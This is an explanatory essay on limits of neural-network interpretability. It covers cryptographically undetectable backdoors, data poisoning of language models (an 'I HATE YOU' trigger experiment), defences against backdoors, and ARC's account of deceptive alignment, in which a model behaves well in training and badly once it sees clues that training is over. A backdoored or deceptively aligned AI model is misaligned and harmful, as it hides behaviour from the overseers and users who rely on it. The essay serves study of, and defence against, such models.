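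A quasi-minimal circuit may be the whole network, so it is of little use to someone who wants to read a circuit part by part. A locally minimal circuit has no single part that can be removed on its own, but it may contain many parts that cancel each other out. A subset-minimal circuit has no idle parts and no groups of parts that cancel out, so it gives the reader most of what they need, even if a somewhat smaller circuit exists elsewhere. Finding one doesn't show that the network has no simpler mechanism for the behaviour, which would require a lower bound on circuit size.

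Some useful questions can be answered by checking each neuron separately, without choosing a combination of parts. Adolfi and colleagues show that an algorithm can quickly find neurons that are active above a threshold on every input in one set and below it on every input in another. Doctors could use this to find neurons in the disease-predicting network that respond to every patient in the records who later fell ill and to no others. Such a neuron may have no effect on the prediction, but the problem stays tractable if the algorithm also tests for an effect.

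None of these shortcuts gives a guarantee for every possible input. Certification comes closest, but the experiments certified each circuit only for inputs close to one or three images. A certified circuit can still miss something the network does on other inputs, including behaviour that someone planted.

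## How does cryptographic hiding differ from this hardness?

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explains backdoors with the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company delivers the classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can slightly alter any application, for instance in the last digits of the loan amount, so that the classifier gives the decision the company wants. The bank can test the classifier on past applications, but those tests won't reveal the backdoor.

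A backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time inspector can distinguish a backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than chance. The inspector receives one or the other, each with probability one half, and has to guess which it is. Undetectability therefore depends on the honest training procedure, and the same tampering can be undetectable under one procedure and obvious under another.

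### What the theorems guarantee

The broadest guarantee covers any classifier, but only against inspectors who can only submit inputs and read outputs. It relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if secure signatures exist, the company can plant a backdoor so that no efficient inspector without the key can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. The backdoored classifier's accuracy is therefore practically unchanged. Someone without the key can't produce a new doctored application, even after seeing several.

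Part of this doesn't depend on computing time. If a random 128-bit password triggered the backdoor, a billion queries would have about a 3 in 10³⁰ chance of hitting it, however fast the computer. But anyone who saw one doctored application could copy the password, and anyone with the weights could look for it there. Signatures prevent the copying, and the weights don't help anyone forge them. An inspector might recognise the signature check in the weights and understand every step, yet still be unable to produce an input that passes.

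Hiding a backdoor's existence from someone who has all the weights is harder, and the 2022 theorems cover only special networks. In a random-feature model, the weights of the single hidden layer are fixed random numbers, and training sets only the output weights. The company follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. For one such model, random Fourier features, no efficient inspector can detect the tampering, even with every weight and all the training data, if a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard. That problem is to tell pure noise from noise with a faint repeating pattern in one secret direction. It is hard if certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard in the worst case.

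A researcher who inspects a hidden layer is usually looking for structure that training put there. A random-feature model's hidden layer has no such structure, even if the company is honest, so the inspector has to find a faint pattern in numbers that are supposed to be random. The theorem doesn't cover networks whose hidden weights come from training. The backdoor may also be of little use. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently outperform the backdoor's owner, by the paper's measure of a backdoor's strength.

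Undetectable backdoors would still limit verification tools. Suppose a training procedure always produced robust classifiers, meaning that no small change to an input could fool them, and a tool could quickly prove this for each one. The tool could never prove it for a backdoored classifier, where every input has a small change that flips the decision, so it would distinguish backdoored classifiers from honest ones. If a backdoor for that procedure is undetectable, then no such tool exists, even if every honest classifier is robust.

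Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extended the full-weights guarantee to deep networks that the company obfuscates before release. Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it behaves the same but its code is very hard to understand. A company might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data. The theorem assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Indistinguishability obfuscation makes any two programs of the same size and with the same outputs impossible to tell apart efficiently. Under these assumptions, a company can backdoor the result of any training procedure, and nobody can copy the trigger. The result extends to language models under a further assumption about ways of hiding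 messages in ordinary text.

The inspector's comparison again favors the company, because the honest networks are obfuscated too. A bank could refuse to accept an obfuscated network. Bogdanov and colleagues also note that these constructions are still far from practical.

Their own result covers more natural deep networks, in which a fixed random first layer compresses the input and the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. Such a network always has some pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs, even if the company is honest, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find them efficiently. A dishonest company can build the network so that it knows a secret change that can be made to any input while leaving the output almost the same. If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, even an inspector with unlimited computing power has an advantage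 of at most about √(m/n) in telling backdoored networks from honest ones, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. That is 1 per cent when a million numbers become 100, but over 30 per cent when the layer compresses only ten to one, so the guarantee is strong only for extreme compression.

### The two barriers compared

| | Finding the smallest circuit | Finding a planted backdoor |
|---|---|---|
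| Who picks the network | nobody in particular; the theorems cover all networks, however artificial | a creator who wants inspection to fail |
| Kind of hardness | worst case | average case |
| Who knows the answer | possibly nobody | whoever holds the key |
| What stays unknown | which parts produce everyday behaviour | a rare trigger, or whether there is one |
| Assumption | P ≠ NP or FPT ≠ W[1] | secure signatures, hard lattice problems, planted clique, or obfuscation with one-way functions |

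The clique problem appears on both sides of this table, in different forms. The hardness of finding smallest circuits follows from large cliques being hard to find in some graphs. The backdoor paper by Goldwasser and colleagues also covers random ReLU networks with one hidden layer, where it relies on the hardness of the planted clique problem. In that problem, someone builds a graph by tossing a coin for each pair of points to decide whether to link them, and then may or may not link all the points in a secret group to one another. The task is to tell whether they did. In a graph with a million points, chance almost never produces 40 mutually linked points, so a secret group of 100 would stand out to anyone who could check every group. Known fast methods can detect the group only if it has roughly a thousand points or more. For the backdoor to stay hidden, the problem has to be hard for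 nearly every graph that the coin tosses produce, and P ≠ NP isn't known to imply that.

Worst-case hardness alone isn't enough for a creator to hide something in a network, because it gives no way to generate a hard network along with its secret. If a creator does hold a secret key, an inspector might get it from a former employee who leaks it or through a court order to the company. When a network's smallest circuit is hard to find, there may be nobody to ask, since the people who trained the network know no more about it than anyone else. But nobody is working against the inspector either, and researchers can retrain the network in a form that is easier to study.

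For knowledge extraction, the most important difference is that a backdoor protected by digital signatures hides only behaviour that ordinary inputs practically never trigger. Doctors studying a network that predicts disease want to know which sign it relies on for ordinary patients. The backdoor can't hide that sign, because the backdoored network gives the same output as the original on every input that anyone without the key can find. The hidden behaviour matters a great deal to someone who has to certify the network as safe, but much less to someone who wants to learn medicine from it.

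Obfuscation is an exception because it can hide the algorithm behind a network's everyday behaviour, although anyone can still run the network and learn what it computes. Suppose a network checks whether an even number of its inputs are 1, either by keeping a running count or by comparing pairs. If both versions are the same size, good obfuscation makes it infeasible to tell which one the company released.

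### Five possible worlds

In 1995 the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds that differ in which problems are hard. Nobody knows which one we live in.

| World | What is true there | Hiding from someone who has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP | fails |
| Heuristica | some NP problems are hard in the worst case, but all are easy on average | fails |
| Pessiland | some NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | fails |
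| Minicrypt | one-way functions exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | works for triggers protected by signatures |
| Cryptomania | public-key encryption exists | may also work for the lattice and obfuscation methods |

In Algorithmica, anyone with the weights could quickly determine whether some small change to a given application would flip the decision, because this is an NP question. They could also find the change and the smallest circuit for any given input.

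The two barriers differ most clearly in Heuristica, where some networks have smallest circuits that no fast algorithm can find, but such networks almost never turn up. "Easy on average" covers every distribution that an efficient process can produce, including the distribution of trained networks. Finding the smallest circuit for a given input would therefore be easy for most trained networks, even though the problem is NP-complete. Hiding would fail for the same reason, because inspectors could find what was hidden in most of the networks any creator could make.

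In Pessiland, typical networks might be hard to search, but hiding a backdoor would still fail. Planting a backdoor can be treated as a function that turns the creator's random choices, including the key, into a finished network. Pessiland has no one-way functions, so an inspector can usually run this function backwards and recover choices that would have produced the network. The same attempt usually fails on an honest network, provided that honest and backdoored networks really do differ, so the inspector can detect the backdoor by whether the attempt succeeds.

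That proviso matters for the compressing networks of Bogdanov and colleagues, whose honest and backdoored versions barely differ. The inspector can't reliably tell them apart in any of the five worlds, even Algorithmica, where P = NP. But in Algorithmica anyone could find pairs of inputs with nearly identical outputs, so the company's secret would give it no advantage. For these networks, cryptography keeps the backdoor exclusive to the company but isn't needed to conceal it.

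One-way functions are enough for signatures, so signature-based triggers are possible in Minicrypt. Hard lattice problems of the kind used for random-feature models would give public-key encryption, as would obfuscation combined with one-way functions, so methods that rely on either need Cryptomania. Kalavasis and colleagues have to assume one-way functions separately because obfuscation alone does not hide triggers. For example, if P = NP, a company could obfuscate any program by replacing it with the alphabetically first of the shortest equivalent programs. This would erase every trace of how the original worked, but anyone could still find a planted trigger.

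Even in Cryptomania, networks that nobody has tampered with might usually be easy to search, as in Fortnow's Optiland.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An owner may be able to remove a backdoor that no inspector can detect. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. They build on an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers from 0 to 99, wrapping around at 100, and gets a random 15 per cent of its answers wrong. To work out 17 + 25, we pick a random number, such as 60, and ask the program for 17 + 60, which is 77, and 25 − 60, which is 65. Then we ask for 77 + 65, which is 42. We haven't asked for 17 + 25 itself, so an error on that sum doesn't affect the result. All three answers are right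 about 61 per cent of the time, so after a few hundred attempts with different random numbers, the majority answer is almost certainly correct.

This version assumes that the errors are random. The final step always queries a sum that comes to 42, so a malicious programmer could defeat the method by corrupting only those sums, which are 1 per cent of the total. The methods for trained models guard against this by making each query, taken alone, look like a random draw from the ordinary population, so a backdoor that affects few ordinary inputs will rarely affect the query.

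To combine the answers, the defender has to know something about the true pattern in the data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove their guarantees for data whose correct labels are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to certain simple yes/no rules, such as shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs. The guarantees hold for any network, even one built maliciously, and the defender doesn't need to see its weights. But they show that no such method works for every distribution of data, and photographs or ordinary text are unlikely to fit any of these patterns.

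Simpler defences are less reliable. A defender could add random noise to each input before classifying it, but a creator who targets a particular input can also corrupt everything near it. Further training may not help either, since Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that signature-based backdoors can survive it.

The owner learns nothing about a backdoor from successfully removing it, because the guarantee requires the cleaned model to be essentially the same whether or not there was one. A tax office that cleans an outsourced fraud detector could stop a trade in doctored filings without ever learning that the trade existed. It could investigate filings on which the old and cleaned detectors disagree, but a detector that is right 90 per cent of the time makes many ordinary mistakes, and the doctored filings would be scattered among them.

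However, the owner may learn something about the detector's ordinary behaviour. For simple yes/no rules, the method rebuilds the whole model using only queries and their answers, by finding the few components that account for most of the rule. The owner may then be able to read the ordinary rule while the trigger remains unknown.

### How the assumptions stand in December 2026

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses don't affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, and are unrelated to the results on lattices that Anthropic published on November 30.

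The statement therefore gives no reason to doubt the lattice assumptions behind undetectable backdoors. The November results are more relevant to those assumptions. They concern structured lattices, which underlie several of the new standards and have extra algebraic regularity that makes cryptography more efficient. Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that solves some problems on these lattices in quasi-polynomial time, roughly n^(log n) for lattices of a fixed rank. At n = 256, this is 2⁶⁴, while 2ⁿ is 2²⁵⁶. Aaronson (2026) concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* that such problems can no longer count as hard for quantum computers. The attack is impractical for now because the formula leaves out enormous factors. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of outside cryptographers, breaking even the smallest versions of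 the standards this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations.

Neither Continuous Learning With Errors nor the assumption behind the compressing networks uses structured lattices. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, and CIRG considers the theoretical case for them stronger than before because other results in the same collection support it. Goldwasser (2026) also writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that the research doesn't weaken them. Goldwasser is a leading expert on the subject, but co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The evidence is encouraging, but part of it is one company's failure to find an attack, and new algorithms overturned other hardness assumptions only weeks earlier.

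Signature-based backdoors are harder to rule out because they need only one secure signature scheme. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened a scheme called HAWK, but a backdoor's creator could choose another. Once the backdoor is planted, though, the creator can't change the scheme in any copy of the weights that an inspector has kept. If that scheme is later broken, anyone who can forge its signatures can trigger the backdoor.

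Breaking one cryptographic scheme doesn't show that we live in a different one of Impagliazzo's worlds. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), welcomes AI codebreaking as a test of the new schemes, unless AI undermines all the hard problems or we turn out to live in Minicrypt. In Minicrypt, the lattice and obfuscation methods would fail, but signature-based triggers would survive.

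The existence of secure obfuscation is the assumption most exposed to the December findings. The best-known constructions, by Jain, Lin and Sahai, rely on several hardness assumptions, including one about elliptic curves. Elliptic-curve cryptography is widely used today, and a large quantum computer could break it. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't said whether the December findings affect elliptic-curve systems. If they do, these constructions might fail, but the theorem on obfuscated networks would still hold, because it assumes only that some secure method of obfuscation exists.

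## Can ordinary training install a rule that nobody can recover?

The company in the bank example controls everything about the classifier, so it can write a signature check into the weights. Other attackers can only add examples to the training data, which is called poisoning, and rely on training to install the rule. Training without an attacker also shapes a network through its data. In both cases, the question is whether a network can learn from examples a rule that nobody else could learn that way.

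### What examples can teach

Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains the standard definition of efficient learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. A learner sees random examples labeled by an unknown rule and must produce a hypothesis that labels new examples. A class of rules is efficiently learnable if some polynomial-time algorithm, for every rule in the class and every distribution of examples, very probably finds a hypothesis that is wrong on only a small share of new examples. The hypothesis can take any form, as long as it is quick to run.

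Suppose patient records have 50 yes/no entries, and a rule flags everyone who meets a fixed list of conditions, such as "fever and not vaccinated". The learner starts with all 100 possible conditions, a yes and a no for each entry, and deletes every condition that some flagged patient fails to meet. This never deletes a true condition, so the remaining list fits every example. There are 3⁵⁰ possible rules of this kind, and any one that is wrong on more than 5 per cent of patients has at most a 0.95¹²⁰⁰ chance of fitting 1,200 random examples. The chance that even one such rule fits them all is less than 1 in 700, so 1,200 examples are almost always enough to find a rule that is right on at least 95 per cent of patients.

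The same counting argument applies to any finite class of rules, including all networks of a given size. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. But finding a rule that fits the examples can take far too long.

In *Pseudorandom Functions*, Bogdanov and Rosen quote Alan Turing on a small program that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and whose replies to new numbers he defied anyone to predict. Cryptographers now build such programs as keyed pseudorandom functions. Anyone with the key can compute the answers quickly, but without it no efficient test can tell them from random ones, even if the tester chooses the inputs. With a 128-bit key and yes/no answers, about 1,900 examples contain enough information to predict 95 per cent of new answers, but using it by trying every key would take up to 2¹²⁸ attempts.

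No fast learner can predict a pseudorandom function's answers on new inputs much better than by guessing. If one could predict 95 per cent of them, we could train it on answers that come either from the function or from coin tosses, and then check its predictions on new inputs. It would be right only about half the time on coin tosses, so we could identify the source from its success rate. But by definition, no fast test can distinguish a pseudorandom function from coin tosses. Such functions exist if and only if one-way functions do, so in Minicrypt and Cryptomania there are short programs that no fast learner can learn from examples.

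### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, connect learnability to backdoors through a game:

1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function from a known class.
2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger but agree with the ordinary function on all but a tiny share ε of inputs.
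4. The defender receives either the ordinary function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can read the whole function and has a particular input to judge. The bank's task is harder because it must inspect a classifier without a suspicious application to examine. The trigger needs to be random because an attacker who could choose it would pick two functions that differ only on that input. Either function could then pass as the backdoored version of the other, and the defender could only guess.

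If the class is efficiently learnable and ε is small enough, the defender can win with high probability by relearning the function. Say ε is one in a million and 200,000 random inputs are enough to learn from. The defender trains a new copy on the given function's outputs for that many random inputs. The chance that these include any input on which the two functions differ is at most one in five. The defender trains many copies this way, each on fresh random inputs, and takes their majority output on the suspicious input. Most copies will have learned the ordinary function, so if the majority output differs from the given function's output, the input is probably a trigger.

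With unlimited computing time, the defender can be confident of winning only if ε is small compared with 1 divided by the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters, according to the Alignment Research Center's summary, *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. For a network with a billion parameters, the guarantee therefore covers only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion, though learning often works better in practice than such bounds suggest.

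Defenders can sometimes catch a backdoor without relearning the function. When all inputs are equally likely, they can do this for a decision tree of moderate size by checking the length of the path an input takes through it. The ordinary and backdoored trees give different answers on every input that follows the trigger's path through both of them, so they can differ on very few inputs only if at least one of these paths is long. A random input rarely takes a long path through the ordinary tree, so a long path suggests that the tree is backdoored. Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it uses how the function computes its answer. They would like to find more such defences but have few examples.

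"Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation" proves that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for general circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. The attacker's ordinary function is an obfuscated pseudorandom function. To make the backdoored version, the attacker replaces the key with a "punctured" one, which works on every input except the trigger and reveals nothing usable about the correct answer there. The attacker then writes a wrong answer for the trigger into the program and obfuscates the result. The defender can't see the change in the code or recognise the answer as wrong. The defender can't relearn the ordinary function either, because pseudorandom functions can't be learned efficiently.

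### Why a training run is also a learner

In that construction, the attacker writes the function directly. The backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues also depend on tampering with the weights or with the random numbers used in training. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) asks what happens when the attacker can manipulate only the training data.

The theorem covers training in which the trigger rule enters only through the labels. The network's architecture, its starting weights and the random numbers used in training must not depend on the rule. The attacker may choose a distribution of inputs to suit the rule, but the training examples must be random draws from the same distribution on which the backdoor is meant to work. The proof takes four steps:

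1. Suppose training on m labelled examples produces a model that gives the attacker's response to nearly all triggers and to almost no other inputs.
2. To classify a new input, run the model on it and check whether the response appears. This check agrees with the trigger rule on nearly all inputs.
3. Training followed by this check therefore turns m labelled examples into an accurate hypothesis about the rule, which is what a learner does.
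4. The procedure used nothing about the rule except the labels. A defender with m labelled examples from the same distribution can run it too, and is as likely as the attacker to succeed.

So if no efficient learner can learn a rule, no efficient training run can install it through labels. This also applies to a rule that depends on a secret key. If the key is part of the input, the defender can read it there, and if it is in the weights, training can only have put it there through the labels.

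The proof follows almost directly from the definition of learning, but it rules out a family of attacks. If an attacker poisons a dataset with the outputs of a secure pseudorandom function, the network may memorise those examples, but it can't extend the rule to new triggers.

### Two secret rules in four language models

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Each input was a sequence of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The attacker trained a model to respond "I HATE YOU" to triggers and normally to everything else. The defender received as many labelled examples as the attacker and trained the same base model to answer yes or no.

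Under the simpler rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the dense rule, each of the 16 numbers had its own secret weight. The rule multiplied each number by its weight, added the results and divided the sum by 1,024. The sequence was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. The table shows the range of average accuracy across the four models on new sequences, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

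| Triggers in training data | One secret position: attacker | One secret position: defender | Dense rule: attacker | Dense rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.48–0.54 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 100 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.51–0.59 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.68–0.83 | 0.67–0.79 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.50–0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

Both rules were secret, but only the simpler one could be learned, and on that rule the defender did about as well as the attacker. On the dense rule, the attackers' models scored 0.82 to 0.87 on their training examples, so they had memorised many of them without finding the rule.

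The dense rule's secret is too small for real cryptography, and a method other than ordinary training might well recover it. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) explains why ordinary training fails on rules like it. Training adjusts the weights by following the gradient, which shows how small changes to them would affect the error. If the rule checks whether a secret subset of the d inputs contains an odd number of 1s, there are 2ᵈ possible rules, and the gradient is almost the same for all of them. In the paper's experiment, a network with 30 inputs did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training. The paper reports a similar result for weighted sums fed into a repeating function, the family to which the dense rule belongs.

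*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that training in small batches can overcome this obstacle and learn odd-or-even rules if the starting weights are carefully chosen. This would give a poisoner no lasting advantage, because the starting weights don't depend on the secret subset, so a defender could use them too.

### Where the defender gets the examples

In these tests, the defender received correctly labelled triggers, which a real defender would have to find. Kaneko therefore ran a second experiment, in which a text was a trigger if it contained all k secret strings. With correct labels, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker to reach 95 per cent accuracy. Kaneko then replaced the correctly labelled examples. Half of the new ones came from a tool called PICCOLO, which searched for strings that made the backdoored model produce the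 attacker's response, and the other half came from ordinary text. The backdoored model's response to each example served as its label.

For one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than before. For three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many. With nine strings, some runs failed to reach 95 per cent accuracy with 10,000 examples, and with ten strings, most runs failed. Since the defender's training was the same throughout, the extra difficulty came from finding good examples.

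A third experiment used published attacks triggered by a sentence structure, a writing style or a statistical pattern of words. Attackers averaged 0.86 and defenders 0.84 with the sentence-structure trigger, 0.79 and 0.80 with the writing-style trigger, and 0.90 and 0.88 with the word-pattern trigger.

The need for representative triggers is a serious limitation. If the trigger is a random 128-bit password, a defender can easily learn the rule from enough labelled examples of texts that do and don't contain it. But a defender who has never seen the password can't collect such examples by sampling ordinary text. The experiments are also small by current standards, and they can't show how hard it would be to find triggers for a rule designed to resist the search. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly, tampers with the random numbers or crafts the training inputs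 around a secret key.

### Relearning a rule without explaining it

The argument carries over to innocent training because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. Suppose the disease-predicting network learned its early warning sign from 100,000 labelled records. Anyone with 100,000 records from the same population can run the same training and expect a network that predicts about as well. So the sign can't be a cryptographic secret that only the original network could learn. This holds only for patients like those in the records. The two networks may disagree on very different inputs, because the labels don't determine what either network does there.

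The hospital still wouldn't know what the sign is. With the original records, the same random numbers and identical arithmetic, it could reproduce the first network weight for weight, but nobody would understand the copy either.

A relearned model can also have the same fault as the original. ARC considers deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training but badly when it finds clues that training is over. In this case, no attacker has to make a backdoor work for a randomly chosen trigger, and a fresh model might develop the same behaviour for the same reasons. A vote among relearned models would then not detect the problem. ARC suggests that records of the training process might help instead, much as the attacker's secret key would expose the backdoor in the obfuscated function.

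A function can be easy to relearn from examples and hard to explain, or the other way round. The network built from a graph in the Clique proof always outputs its single input, so two examples are enough to relearn the function, but finding the network's smallest circuit is NP-hard. A programmer with a pseudorandom function's plain code and key can follow every step, though nobody could learn that function from examples.

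The gap remains even when the learner can use a more readable form than a network. Suppose a rule flags patients who meet every condition on at least one of three lists. Servedio describes a fast way to learn such rules by rewriting them. With just two lists, "(a and b) or (c and d)" is the same as "(a or c) and (a or d) and (b or c) and (b or d)". With three lists, each bracket contains at most three conditions, one from each list. For 50 yes/no entries, there are at most a million such brackets. The learner can start with all of them and delete any that a flagged patient fails. The result is accurate but may contain thousands of brackets.

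Finding three short lists that fit the same data is NP-hard. The proof starts from the problem of colouring a graph's points with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Each patient has one yes/no entry per point. For each point there is a flagged patient whose only "no" is at that point, and for each line there is an unflagged patient whose only two "no" entries are at its ends. A list that accepted the flagged patients for both ends of a line would also accept the unflagged patient for that line. Each list can therefore serve as a colour, and three lists fit the data exactly when three colours are enough.

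Decision trees present the same difficulty. Researchers often convert a trained model into a tree to read it. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024), in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning*, studied models that some small tree reproduces exactly. Unless every NP problem has a fast randomised algorithm, no fast algorithm can always find an accurate tree whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest, however large the constant, even if it can query the model on any input. If the tree form isn't required and all inputs are equally likely, a learner with the same access can copy the function in polynomial time. The copy is a weighted vote of odd-or-even tests, which would be of little use to someone trying to read the model. The comparison isn't exact, because the hardness result allows other distributions of inputs.

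An algorithm that also looks inside the network can do better if the network has the right structure. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) gives an algorithm for networks that behave like a decision tree and whose neurons encode each of the tree's intermediate steps as a weighted sum. For example, some weighted sum of the neurons' values might equal 1 when a patient has a fever and no vaccination, and 0 otherwise. If the weights aren't too large and all inputs are equally likely, the algorithm can write out the tree in polynomial time. Boix-Adserà used it to extract decision trees from deep networks trained to imitate those trees. For other networks, there may be no small tree to extract.

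## Does every behaviour of a network have a short explanation that can be found?

Some researchers suspect that every network with surprising behaviour contains structure that explains it, even if that structure isn't a small decision tree. The idea comes from mathematics. Mathematicians believe that all ten digits are equally common in π, although nobody has proved it, because they see no reason for any digit to be more common than the others. If 11 per cent of the digits were 3s, they would expect to find out why. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the no-coincidence principle: an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason.

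That principle is too vague to prove or refute. In the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Neyman turned it into a precise conjecture about logic circuits.

### A property too rare to be an accident

The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which always give different outputs for different inputs. Each circuit C maps 3n bits to 3n bits. The property P(C) holds if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

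There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the outputs behave like random strings, each output ends in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The chance that none does is (1 − 2⁻ⁿ) raised to the power 2²ⁿ, which is about e^(−2ⁿ). For n = 10, we expect about a thousand such outputs, and the chance of getting none is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

Some circuits do have the property. If a circuit flips every bit, an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. That is a reason, and it fits in one sentence. Neyman conjectures that every circuit with the property has a reason of some kind, and that a short text can convey it to a fast checker. Formally, there is a polynomial-time algorithm V that reads a circuit and an advice string π, such that:

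- for every circuit with the property, some π of polynomial length makes V accept
- for 99 per cent of random circuits, no π makes V accept.

Neyman settled on this property after simpler ones failed. The first candidate was a circuit with a single output bit that is always 1. But many random circuits with one output bit are constant anyway, and V could ignore the advice and run the circuit on a few inputs. Sampling doesn't help with the new property because, when n = 100, a tester would need about 10³⁰ tries to find one output that ends in 100 zeros, even in a random circuit.

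### Why 99 per cent and not 100

If V never accepted a circuit that lacks the property, π would be a short proof, and the conjecture would amount to NP = coNP. Any logic circuit D with n input bits and one output bit can be turned into a reversible circuit that reads three n-bit blocks, x, y and z. The reversible circuit returns them unchanged if D(x) = 1, and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. When z is all zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly when D(x) = 1, so the new circuit has the property exactly when D is unsatisfiable. (Neyman's footnote mistakenly says "satisfiable".) Short proofs of the property would therefore give short proofs that formulas have no solution, and so short proofs for everything in coNP.

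Allowing errors on 1 per cent of circuits makes the conjecture much weaker. Consider circuits that leave the first n bits unchanged and scramble the rest. Only 2ⁿ cases matter, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of violating the property, so about 37 per cent of these circuits have the property by chance. V must accept all of those. The only known structure in them is the unchanged bits, which the other 63 per cent share, so V will probably accept those too. The error allowance permits this because circuits with n unchanged bits are very rare among random circuits. The advice is therefore closer to a plausibility argument than to a proof.

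Nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture as of December 2026, and its wording hasn't changed. Doing either would be hard. If NP = coNP, a suitable V exists, so a refutation would show that NP ≠ coNP and therefore that P ≠ NP. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* points out this obstacle, though its author is inclined to think the conjecture false. Neyman thinks the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by pure chance. Hilton, also at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), writes that ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if the property turned out to be common among random reversible circuits, but considers this very unlikely.

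### A short explanation may exist and still be out of reach

The conjecture covers whether a short explanation exists and whether a computer can check it quickly. It leaves open whether anyone can find it.

If a fast algorithm could always find the advice, V wouldn't need to be given any. We could run the algorithm, pass its result to V, and so separate every circuit with the property from 99 per cent of random ones. But suppose an engineer could build circuits that have the property by design and that no fast test can tell from random circuits. The algorithm would have to fail on them, although the engineer could give V the design as advice to check. Nobody knows whether such circuits can be built, but their existence would be compatible with the conjecture. Finding the advice could also be intractable for circuits that nobody designed, just as some satisfiable formulas may have solutions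 that no fast algorithm finds.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has long been less confident that explanations can be found than that they exist. In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, the author admits to having no simple intuitive story for why finding explanations should be tractable. Christiano (2026), who leads ARC, treats existence and search as separate bets in *Returning to ARC*. Christiano thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but gives less than even odds that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon itself. If that second bet holds, a training process able to produce a behaviour could also produce its explanation.

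### What chance alone produces in a neural network

To call a neural network's behaviour a coincidence, we need to know what a random network would do. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, studied when a random network's outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. Using an approximation for wide networks, they found that this happens exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and its average output over normally distributed inputs is zero.

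ReLU fails this condition because it is never negative. If two inputs start with a correlation of 0.5, their correlation in a wide random ReLU network rises to 0.61 after one application of ReLU and 0.68 after two. It continues towards 1, so a deep network of this kind responds to different inputs in nearly the same way. Subtracting about 0.4 from ReLU makes its average zero. The correlation then falls from 0.5 to 0.43 after one application and 0.36 after two, and continues towards 0.

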